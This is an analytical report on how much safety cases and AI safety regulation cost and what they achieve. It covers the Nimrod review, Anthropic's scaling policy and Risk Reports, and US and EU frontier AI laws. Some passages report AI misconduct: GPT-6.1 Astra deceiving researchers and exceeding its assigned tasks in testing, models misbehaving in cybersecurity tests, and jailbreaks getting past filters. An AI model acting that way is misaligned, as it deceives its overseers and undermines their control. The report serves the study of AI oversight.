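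### How a cheap document displaced safety work

The safety case cost about £100,000 a year, roughly as much as one or two engineers, for a fleet that was supporting two wars. It can't have taken much engineering time away from other work, so the overhead was negligible when measured in hours, as in the surveys of US scientists.

The safety case did harm because people stopped examining the hazards once they believed the analysis was complete. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, which Haddon-Cave said should have been a "wake up call". The safety case was finished four months later with H73 still marked as tolerable. The regulator's manual notes that the false entry about fire suppression could also have discouraged further thought about fire in that bay. *DesCert* (2022), a paper on designing systems that are easy to certify, similarly argues that the safety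 case drew attention away from the simple requirement to keep fuel and ignition apart.

Suppose that in any year there is a 10% chance that an engineer worried about leaks gets the bay re-examined, and that a signed document calling the hazard tolerable halves that chance. (Both figures are invented.) Over ten years, the document raises the probability that the flaw goes unnoticed from 35% to 60%, even though it takes none of that engineer's time. In the first section's model, the document's assurance value is negative.

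There was arguably little analysis for the safety case to displace. The flaws had gone unnoticed for decades before anyone wrote one, and Haddon-Cave mainly describes the document as a lost opportunity to find them. The fire might well have happened without it. But the ministry was dismantling other safeguards in those years. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, lists the abolition of the post of RAF chief engineer and the end of full airworthiness audits. That left the safety case as the best remaining chance to catch the hazard.

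The chapter attributes these losses to financial targets, including a 20% cut in the logistics organisation's costs, rather than to faith in paperwork. It finds that the project team's leaders neglected the safety case because they were so preoccupied with savings. A former senior officer told the review that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this, since savings are easier to measure than safety. Less compliance work would not have helped the project team, which needed to spend more time on the safety case and use that time for analysis.

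### The review's remedies

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. He said they should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". The armed forces would write the documents themselves, and the people who fly and maintain the aircraft would have a major role.

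Haddon-Cave (2017) explained in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that consultants padded military safety cases to justify their invoices and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. A short list of hazards in order of severity would have made it much harder to hide that 40% of them were open, but a shorter document can't make a contractor honest. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it applied its own procedures, and apologised for them.

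A safety case needs to stay in use because aircraft and their uses change. The full Nimrod safety case was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site. If the people running the fleet had consulted it regularly, the rupture on XV227 would have been an obvious reason to reconsider H73.

The best-supported remedy is to have operators take part, since they could have corrected at least two of the four errors in the table from their own experience. It also takes the most scarce time. Outsourcing spares front-line engineers the paperwork, and a 1998 airworthiness review had already found the Nimrod force short of people and experience. Asking those engineers to help write the safety case takes them away from some maintenance. Their involvement is worthwhile if they contribute facts that nobody else has, but not if they only fill in a template.

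The government accepted almost all of the review's recommendations, and the Military Aviation Authority began work in April 2010, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The authority's manual makes the operator responsible for the safety case throughout an aircraft's life. It keeps the definition of a safety case that Haddon-Cave wanted to replace, and it doesn't adopt the name "risk case". The review did not quickly change how people wrote safety cases. The authority admits that later ones were "all too often" just stores of evidence, with no argument connecting the evidence to the claim that the aircraft was safe. Its reforms were partly a response to a study it commissioned, which reported in 2016, seven years after the review.

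### Whether the method or its users failed

Defenders of safety cases say that the Nimrod team misused a good method. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that a properly prepared case would have saved the aircraft, and concludes that safety cases are crucial but only if people use them effectively. Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" in 2017. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, had described the typical misuses in 2008. They include treating the document itself as the goal and writing the case after the design is final, when its writers can only make excuses for the problems they find.

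This defence is hard to test, because its supporters can blame any failure on misuse. Regulators need to know how organisations usually respond to a demand for a safety case, and the record is discouraging. Haddon-Cave found a dozen common faults in military safety cases. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard many of the same complaints by 2001, the year work on the Nimrod case began. One railway inspector told Cullen that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective", and another witness said that auditors tended to follow paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice.

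The critics' more basic objection is that the format encourages bias. Nancy Leveson, a prominent American critic, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Competent outside reviewers are a good defence against this, but *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal to reform the method, notes that they are usually brought in late and only occasionally. It proposes that people writing a safety case search systematically for reasons their argument might be wrong and record how they answered each one. They could also write a "countercase", an argument that the system is unsafe.

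A countercase might well have worked for the Nimrod, because a team told to argue that the bay was dangerous could have used facts the RAF already had. Earlier flights had shown that fuel could escape during refuelling and get back in through joints further along the fuselage. Crews knew that the duct was in use throughout the flight, and the bay visibly had no fire suppression. AI companies that write reports on the risk of their own models face the same temptation to argue for safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, cites the Nimrod review.

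### How thin the evidence is

The largest practical trial of safety cases was in the North Sea. In 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform and killed 167 people, and from 1993 Britain required a safety case for every offshore installation. The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) estimates the industry's compliance costs at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. The estimate covers repairs and modifications as well as documents, so much of the money went to substantive safety work.

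The Executive, which enforced the regulations, reported "a substantial reduction in risk". But it drew on risk figures from a limited number of the companies' own safety cases, and such figures can be far from the truth, as the Nimrod shows. Workers also said they felt more confident now that installations needed an accepted safety case, but officials had felt confident about the Nimrod for the same reason.

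Interviews with managers, which Aberdeen University conducted for the Executive, are more informative. Many managers said that the detailed risk calculations were useful, for instance in revealing risks they hadn't known about. They also complained of bureaucracy, and one company had to write separate safety cases for installations of identical design. Nine of the 21 companies said that the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other 12 mainly credited Lord Cullen's report on the disaster, which had recommended the regulations. The study can't separate the effect of the safety cases from that of the disaster itself, which killed 167 people.

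Decades later, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins still found little serious research into whether safety cases are of net value, as they report in *Safety Cases*. All three work at York, where much of the method was developed, so they have no obvious reason to understate its benefits. The main study they found of the method's effectiveness relied on published literature and on interviews in which practitioners assessed themselves. Other accounts of successful projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes". They accept that the money for a safety case probably comes out of some other safety activity, and that the rival approach of having engineers follow detailed technical standards for their industry might be a better use of it.

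Habli and colleagues add that most other safety methods also lack good evidence, so safety cases should be judged against those alternatives. An experiment like the ones on trial monitoring would be difficult because no company is likely to pay to certify the same system twice, and serious accidents are too rare to show a difference. Habli and colleagues suggest starting by observing how engineers actually write safety cases. They raise the possibility that the benefit comes from the slow, manual work, which forces engineers to understand their own system. If that is right, software that drafts the document would save time but remove the benefit.

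## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the time of its safety staff

Frontier AI developers began writing their own safety rules before any law required them to. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies had followed by early 2026. Like the Nimrod project team, Anthropic judges the safety of something it needs to keep running. It also sets the requirements, so it can drop one that gets in the way of its business as easily as one that wastes its safety staff's time, and outsiders may struggle to tell the difference. In February 2026 it replaced much of the policy, and the man who led the rewrite argued that the old version had been distorting safety work.

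### What the policy required from 2023

The policy rested on if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards. It called each set an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 was meant to stop people with fairly modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. It required filters on what the model would answer and better protection against theft of its weights. Anthropic (2026) explains in its announcement of the new version that it left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it couldn't yet specify safeguards for models several generations away.

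If Anthropic couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time, it was supposed to pause developing and releasing models. But Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance centre GovAI, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this commitment always had an exception. The original exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. A broader version in 2024 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

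Staff had to test a model, at first every three months, to find out whether it had reached a threshold. This schedule provides the best evidence that the policy crowded out safety work. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the three-month interval made teams prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones and better methods. In a review of its first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Staff had used the extra days to improve their elicitation, the techniques for drawing out everything a model can do, so meeting the deadline would have produced a worse test.

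In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, with an earlier test if a model's effective computing power grew fourfold. If a round of tests takes a team six weeks, four rounds a year leave 28 weeks for improving the tests, and two rounds leave 40. But a dangerous ability that appears just after a test can go unnoticed for six months instead of three.

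The same review found shortfalls unrelated to bureaucracy. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and a better way to track its compliance.

### Karnofsky's case against the old policy

Holden Karnofsky helped to invent this kind of policy, working on the idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. He began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its policy, and joined full time in January 2025 with the policy as his main job. He pushed for the rewrite for about a year and led the work on it. He is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He therefore knows from the inside how the policy affected staff, and he has strong reasons to want the company to do well.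 He would not qualify as an outside reviewer under the policy, because it excludes anyone with a close personal relationship at the company.

Karnofsky published his argument as a personal view on the day Anthropic released version 3.0. He wrote that the people who care most about safety often do the work that a policy creates, so a demanding policy can pull them away from what should be their top priorities, which is the crowding out described in the first section. He also warned that staff who find a requirement unreasonable may try hard to satisfy its wording and lose sight of its purpose. He presented both as general dangers of overambitious policies. He did not say how many hours Anthropic's staff spent on compliance or name any project they abandoned because of it.

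The ASL-3 standard required Anthropic to protect its model weights. Karnofsky says the company concentrated on a few measures, mainly a limit on how fast data can leave its systems, which makes it slow to steal something as large as a model. He thinks this focus was a reasonable bet, but worries that Anthropic may have neglected many small, dull improvements that protect against many kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about what the standard demanded. Some thought it required protection against skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required less, and he thinks the company would probably have met that lower bar without the data limits.

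This complaint is about one kind of substantive safety work, limiting the flow of data, which may have displaced other kinds. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict this, since managers can track a named safeguard much more easily than general good practice. The remedy is to choose a better target, and cutting paperwork would do little to help.

In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended the policy so that the security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Its reason was that the main danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) was more likely to cause than theft. That may be right, but revising the standard just as Anthropic had to meet it makes the company's compliance hard to judge.

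Karnofsky's most serious charge is that the policy made it harder for staff to be honest about whether a model had crossed the ASL-4 threshold. ASL-4 had few details, but staff understood that it would mean protecting the weights from state-backed attackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years, and he saw no way to have that protection ready by then without something like a pause, possibly for years. Declaring that a model had crossed the threshold could therefore have done the company enormous damage, and he felt that staff were under great pressure to find that no model had. He doesn't believe that they made any unreasonable calls.

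The evidence was ambiguous enough for such pressure to matter. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a laboratory trial to find out more, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but it still published a report on the model's sabotage risk. It admitted that ruling out the threshold depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. This fits Karnofsky's view that the staff were under pressure and behaved reasonably, though outsiders can't check how close the decision was.

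### What the old policy achieved

Karnofsky also gives some of the best evidence in the policy's favour, which carries extra weight because he was arguing for replacing the policy. He believes that Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks on weapons questions are stronger than they would have been without the policy or something very like it. Researchers prioritised Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check users' questions and the model's answers, largely because the policy created pressure to do so.

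Besides inventing the filters, Anthropic needed engineers to build them into the live product and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide whom to exempt, and get partners who sell the models on their own platforms to run the same checks. Most of these people had other priorities. The policy gave them a common goal that the company had announced publicly, and it gave a senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the job of pursuing it. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. Anthropic judges that it introduced the safeguards at reasonable cost.

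Writing safety documents could be useful too. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it wanted a document explaining to its board and the public why it believed it met the standard. Karnofsky, who worked on this Safeguards Report, found that collecting information from many parts of the company showed where the biggest weaknesses were and which parts of the argument mattered most. The report still had an effect after staff finished it, because when somebody proposed loosening a filter, colleagues would point out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. Habli and colleagues had suggested that the benefit of a safety case might come from the work of writing it, and Karnofsky's account is one insider's testimony that it can.

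A later pilot report by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) gives a rare indication of how long such work takes. It assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would cause a catastrophe by acting on their own, and they described it as practice for duties that the policy might impose later. The report had four authors, including Karnofsky, and two named internal reviewers, and it concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. They finished the main draft on 20 August 2025, according to Anthropic (2025). They then sent it to an internal Stress-Testing Team and to METR, revised it in response, and published it on 28 October. Review and revision took nearly ten weeks for a report on a single kind of risk, though nobody has said how many hours of work that involved.

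### What version 3.0 put in its place

Anthropic's main reason for rewriting the policy was that one company can't control the total risk from AI. If Anthropic paused while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

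| Subject | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a dangerous capability | Have the matching safeguards ready, or pause | Carry out the company's own plan for that capability and publish an assessment of the risk |
| Stricter safeguards for future models | Company commitments with an escape clause | Recommendations for the whole industry |
| Safety goals | Set by what would keep risk acceptable | A Roadmap of goals meant to be ambitious but achievable |
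| Main documents | Capability and Safeguards Reports, tied to thresholds | Risk Reports every three to six months, covering all released models |

The industry recommendations describe a system in which developers would have to make a strong argument that their models won't cause a catastrophe, and third parties would decide whether the argument was adequate. To limit the burden, Anthropic suggests letting one analysis cover a group of models and trying to spare smaller companies when deciding which developers must provide an analysis.

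The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals Anthropic has set for itself, including finding jailbreaks with its own tests more effectively than the hundreds of outsiders in its reward scheme do, and keeping central records of all critical AI development. Karnofsky defends this approach by arguing that a target motivates people only if they think they can reach it. By 2 April the company had met two of the original goals by launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention rules could improve its safeguards. Both are easier to verify than an improvement in security. Anthropic has since replaced the launch goal with more detailed ones.

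Under the old policy, a safety case had to show that Anthropic met a standard, whereas a Risk Report only has to describe the current level of risk. Karnofsky expects this to make honesty easier. A report must cover the company's released models and some internal ones, the evidence on what they can do, the safeguards in force, and any departure from what the previous report described. It must also explain why the benefits justify the risks.

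These changes add to the amount of writing. Anthropic must now publish a comprehensive report at least twice a year, separate analyses when a model is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed, and updates to the Roadmap. It also gave up a commitment that could have stopped its work. This suggests that the main problem was not the hours that safety staff spent on compliance.

Anthropic has tried to keep the new load manageable. In July 2026 it changed the policy so that a report describes the company as of a date up to 30 days before publication, and its writers do not have to add the latest developments at short notice. It also uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond the policy, to keep the policy focused on the risks the company considers most important.

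### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's second company-wide Risk Report came out on 14 August 2026 and runs to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). After a summary, it covers the risks of a misaligned model doing serious damage, of AI speeding up research too fast, and of chemical and biological weapons, in that order. Another section covers mistakes in training and the benefits of Anthropic's position in the industry. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) went through the report section by section and found almost all of the material new.

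Many people had to contribute to the report. The policy has the company's subject experts write the first draft, then calls for wide internal criticism and approval by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, receive the report afterwards. At least 200 employees must have access to the full text. The report also required detailed knowledge of how Anthropic monitors its models internally, how far the models could replace its researchers, and what had gone wrong in training, which a compliance department couldn't write up without help from the people doing the work.

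No published figure seems to exist for the staff time that went into the report. If each page took 20 hours of research, writing and review, the report would have taken 3,720 hours, or about two people working for a year. Two such reports a year would occupy about four people. A large company could easily afford four more staff, but it would find it much harder to spare four of the people who best understand how to detect misalignment. The total could be several times larger or smaller, and Anthropic could settle this by publishing its own estimate.

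The dates suggest that the staff who wrote the August report were short of time. It appeared ten days before the six-month limit expired and described the company as of 15 July, 30 days earlier, the longest gap allowed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had also asked a Claude model to compare the draft with internal documents and messages, which took 24 minutes. According to its review, one part was more reassuring than the full record supported, and a mechanism for keeping certain material out of training data had repeatedly failed. Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worthwhile to address these two in more detail, but it published the report anyway. The old three-month testing schedule had also forced staff to choose between finishing on time and doing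 the work well.

The report's most important disclosure was that the jailbreak filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors converse with Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody would have seen a warning.

Anthropic used one of its models to screen every message people had sent in 133 million exchanges, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the system. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Reading only 92 conversations saved them a great deal of time, if the model's screening was reliable.

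The gap opened in the month when Anthropic activated ASL-3 and wrote its Safeguards Report, and it was still open when the first Risk Report came out in February 2026. That Risk Report did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Writing a report can expose weaknesses in the parts of a system that the writers think about, but they can still miss other parts, as the Nimrod engineers did. Anthropic has now raised its February rating of its biological risk from very low to low, and says it now thinks other undiscovered problems of this kind are more likely than it had believed.

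Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Senior people inside the company disagreed about the change. The exercise was valuable as assurance partly because it made them have that argument, and partly because other developers could learn from it which gaps to look for in their own systems. It is less clear how much the report reduced Anthropic's own risk, since the company had closed the filter gap months earlier.

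Mowshowitz had doubted that such reports would be useful, but he changed his mind because this one disclosed alarming things that Anthropic could have kept quiet. He still found its safety arguments unconvincing and was inclined to rate the risk of misalignment as medium. Outside reviewers provide more assurance but also create more work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR for the February report.

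### Whether the burden justified dropping the pause

Critics objected most to the loss of the commitment to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund say that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have brought scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. A report that admits to high risk and defends the release is unlikely to cause the same reaction. They also fear that other companies will weaken their commitments without becoming more transparent in return.

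In the European Commission's terms, a pause is an extreme adjustment cost, not an administrative one. It would take little of the safety staff's time and might give them more time to prepare safeguards before the next model. The company would lose revenue and ground to its rivals. Evidence that compliance wastes safety researchers' time is therefore a reason to lengthen the intervals between tests and shorten documents, but not to abandon a pause.

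Karnofsky objects to the pause commitment mainly for reasons other than staff time. He argues that a company that stopped alone would look alarmist, help its competitors and persuade nobody, because the evidence of danger is still too ambiguous. He also thinks that no frontier company would pause for long because of a voluntary policy. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that the prospect of a pause put enormous pressure on risk assessments, since a commitment that everyone expected Anthropic to ignore should have caused little pressure. The pressure probably came from the harm Anthropic would have suffered by publicly breaking its promise, and critics wanted to keep that pressure.

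It is also unclear whether the rewrite removed the pressure. In May 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for novel biological weapons from models that could "significantly help" a dangerous group to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In August the company reported that its models may significantly help such groups but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic says it made the change because the new wording describes the real danger better. Mowshowitz accepts that a company must sometimes loosen its rules, but wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold.

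Anthropic replies that it has kept all its existing safeguards, and it clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. It also promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have made strong safety cases. Both conditions are hard to meet, and Anthropic itself judges whether they hold.

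Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer a company that admits its limits to one that leaves in place a promise it won't honour. They value the Risk Reports, especially for covering models that the company uses only internally. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to redact. Outside review is compulsory only if a model can largely automate AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks for a review. The Trust had not asked for one when the August report came out.

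One of their suggestions is that Anthropic could commit a minimum number of people or amount of money to the goals in its Roadmap. A minimum number of staff for safety work would force the company to hire people for the paperwork instead of using researchers' time, and outsiders could check it more easily than whether a risk is "low".

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI soon showed that test results can stop a release at a frontier company. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch it in October. The model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied,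 cheated, and accessed apps*. In testing, it deceived researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, faults that matter more in a model that people leave to work alone.

The tests had clear assurance value in this case because their results changed a decision. OpenAI hasn't published how many staff hours they took, but even many hours of testing would be easy to justify if it kept a deceptive model away from hundreds of millions of users. If the company had written up the same results and released the model anyway, the tests would have taken as much work and protected far fewer people.

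The decision is some evidence against Karnofsky's prediction that companies won't hold back alone. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that OpenAI had also recently paused development of some models over similar concerns. But OpenAI still had new products to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. Cancelling one release is also a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause that Anthropic's old policy implied.

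Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but finds it worrying that the company could make it alone. If OpenAI had judged the same test results good enough, it seems nobody outside the company could have stopped the release.

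## Disclosure laws for frontier AI in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

California, New York and Illinois now have laws on frontier AI, but none of them licenses models, so state officials couldn't have stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra either. The laws mainly require a developer to publish how it handles catastrophic risk, follow what it published, and report serious incidents to the state. The European Union asks for more, in much the same form. Most of the companies involved already published safety frameworks and test results, so the burden depends on what the laws require beyond that.

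### Who has to comply

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, the law covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 computational operations. BIS had proposed the same threshold. The heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

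Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. Both laws use the same revenue threshold and take effect on 1 January 2027. According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, large developers in Illinois have until 2028 to publish a framework and undergo an audit. As of December 2026, California's law is the only one of the three in force.

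The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, and binds any company that offers such a model in Europe unless the EU's AI Office grants a waiver. The Act describes these companies' duties in broad terms, and a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI spells them out. A company that signs the Code can comply with the Act by following the Code's safety and security chapter. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed. Meta refused, so it has to show that it complies in other ways and can expect more requests for information from the AI Office. The Commission expected signatories to follow the Code from August 2025, and it can enforce the rules from August 2026.

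Few companies are big enough for these laws to affect them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites May 2026 estimates that only three models exceed 10^26 operations and around fifteen fall between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS infers that the US laws cover only xAI and OpenAI. That is probably too few, since Kodama and Chen also list Google and Anthropic, and outsiders have to guess how much computing power a company used.

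### What each law requires

New York and Illinois modelled their laws on California's, so the table gives California's version and notes where the other two depart from it.

| Duty | California | New York and Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one and follow it | New York requires more detail | Write one, follow it and give it to the AI Office |
| Report on each new model | Publish one, which can be part of a longer document | Much the same | Send one to the AI Office |
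| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | New York allows 72 hours instead of 15 days | Report within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | Disclose whether there were any | Illinois requires a yearly audit from 2028 | Use outside evaluators for most new models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

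(For incidents in Illinois, CSIS gives the same deadlines as in California.)

A framework under SB 53 must cover topics including how the company assesses catastrophic risk, works with third parties and protects its model weights. The law doesn't specify how strict the company must be on any of these, but it makes the company's own commitments binding. A developer that breaks its framework can be liable for a fine even if no other rule required the measure it skipped. The report on each model must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and any part third parties played. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that a developer can include this summary in a system card, the document companies already publish when they release a model.

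California also requires large developers to report on models they use internally, because a model could do serious damage before the public sees it. They must send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. They must also let staff who work on risk report dangers anonymously inside the company, and give anyone who does so a monthly update on the investigation.

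The laws differ most in what counts as an incident. The US laws define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. California requires reports of such a catastrophe, of a death or injury from loss of control over a model or from unauthorised access to its weights, and of a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls. The EU also counts serious cybersecurity breaches, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt, a signatory has five days to tell the AI Office, while SB 53 requires no report.

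In the EU, the company must also follow up its first report with an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An incident that takes six months to resolve would require about eight reports. At 32 hours each, the FDA's estimate for a drug safety report, these would take 256 hours, although the updates may take less time and the company would have to investigate the incident anyway.

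### What the duties cost

Critics of the state laws most often quote an estimate by Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation. For *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025), he gave the text of the RAISE Act to several leading language models and asked how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours for each later year.

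At the $150 an hour assumed earlier for the BIS rule, the first year would cost between $160,000 and $420,000. The higher figure would pay for the work of about one and a half people. It is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest that the full duties cover. If the estimate is right, the companies covered can afford to comply.

There is little reason to think the estimate is right, though. Rinehart assessed the bill as it stood in June 2025, when it included regular third-party audits, a ban on deploying "unreasonably" risky models and fines that rose with the cost of computing. New York dropped the audits before the governor signed the bill. Rinehart also estimated how long compliance would take rather than how many hours the law adds, and a company that already has a framework would spend many of those hours without any law.

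A deeper problem with the method is that language models have no record of how long such work takes. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) had tried the approach a few months earlier, asking three models to act as compliance officers. For the BIS reporting rule, ChatGPT estimated 280 hours in the first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140, while the official estimate was 333. Rinehart concluded that the models consistently predicted much higher costs than officials did, but for this rule only Claude's estimate was much higher, and ChatGPT's was lower. For a California privacy rule on risk assessments, Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580 hours against an official 120, and ChatGPT's range of 90 to 250 included the official figure.

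Even if all three models had agreed, they might just have been repeating the same consultants' figures from their training data. Rinehart concedes the estimates are "heroic" and offers them as a gut check on official numbers. That seems a fair use, given how badly GAO found that agencies estimate burdens. But the estimate of 2,810 hours for the RAISE Act is a guess about a version of the bill that never became law.

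The true figure could also be higher, since Anthropic may have spent thousands of hours on a single risk report, though most of that report went beyond what any state requires.

### Where the European figures come from

People debating the cost of AI regulation often cite two other figures, both from 2021. One is that the EU's AI Act adds 17% to the cost of AI, and the other is that it costs a business up to €400,000. Neither figure concerns frontier models.

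The 17% comes from a study led by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, which the European Commission ordered for its impact assessment of the Act. The researchers used the Standard Cost Model to estimate the cost of the duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan, as a share of what a firm invests in one such system. The figure is an upper limit that assumes the firm did none of the required work beforehand. Firms that already tested their software and kept records would pay less, and makers of systems outside the high-risk category would pay nothing.

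The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, published the €400,000 figure the same year. The figure was for a smaller business, with a turnover of €10 million, that deployed one high-risk system. Most of the money would go on setting up a quality management system, which many firms in regulated industries already have.

The Commission's 2021 estimates couldn't have included the duties for general-purpose models, because legislators added those to the proposal later, after the release of ChatGPT. Applying the 17% figure to a $100 million training run gives $17 million, about 40 times the top of Rinehart's range. That is implausible, because the cost of writing a framework doesn't grow in proportion to the computing bill. The €400,000 figure is closer to the top of Rinehart's range, but only by coincidence. It would be 4% of the small firm's turnover and less than 0.1% of a large frontier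 developer's.

### Which duties add work

Cal OES acknowledges on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, and says a law was needed because some of them reported inconsistently and insufficiently. Most of the hours that go into frameworks and system cards are therefore not overhead, because firms would do that work anyway.

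The work of making those documents safe to publish, when a mistake can bring a fine, does count as compliance overhead. The quarterly summaries and incident reports are newer, although a careful company would already assess its internal models and investigate its own accidents. The table shows the additional work that a company already doing all of this voluntarily might face. The hours are invented, except for the FDA's 32 hours for each incident report, because no developer seems to have published its own.

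| Duty under SB 53 | What the company already did | Extra hours a year | Who has the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Published one | 100 | Mostly lawyers |
| Reports on four new models | Published system cards | 80 | Mostly lawyers |
| Four summaries on internal use | Assessed the risk | 160 | Safety staff |
| Five incident reports | Investigated the incidents | 160 | Safety staff and engineers |

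The total is 500 hours, or $75,000. Safety staff and engineers would do 320 of those hours, about eight weeks of one person's time. That is a small loss, though a real one if the person's skills are scarce. The hours would have to be ten times higher for SB 53 to take up as much as the time of two full-time experts.

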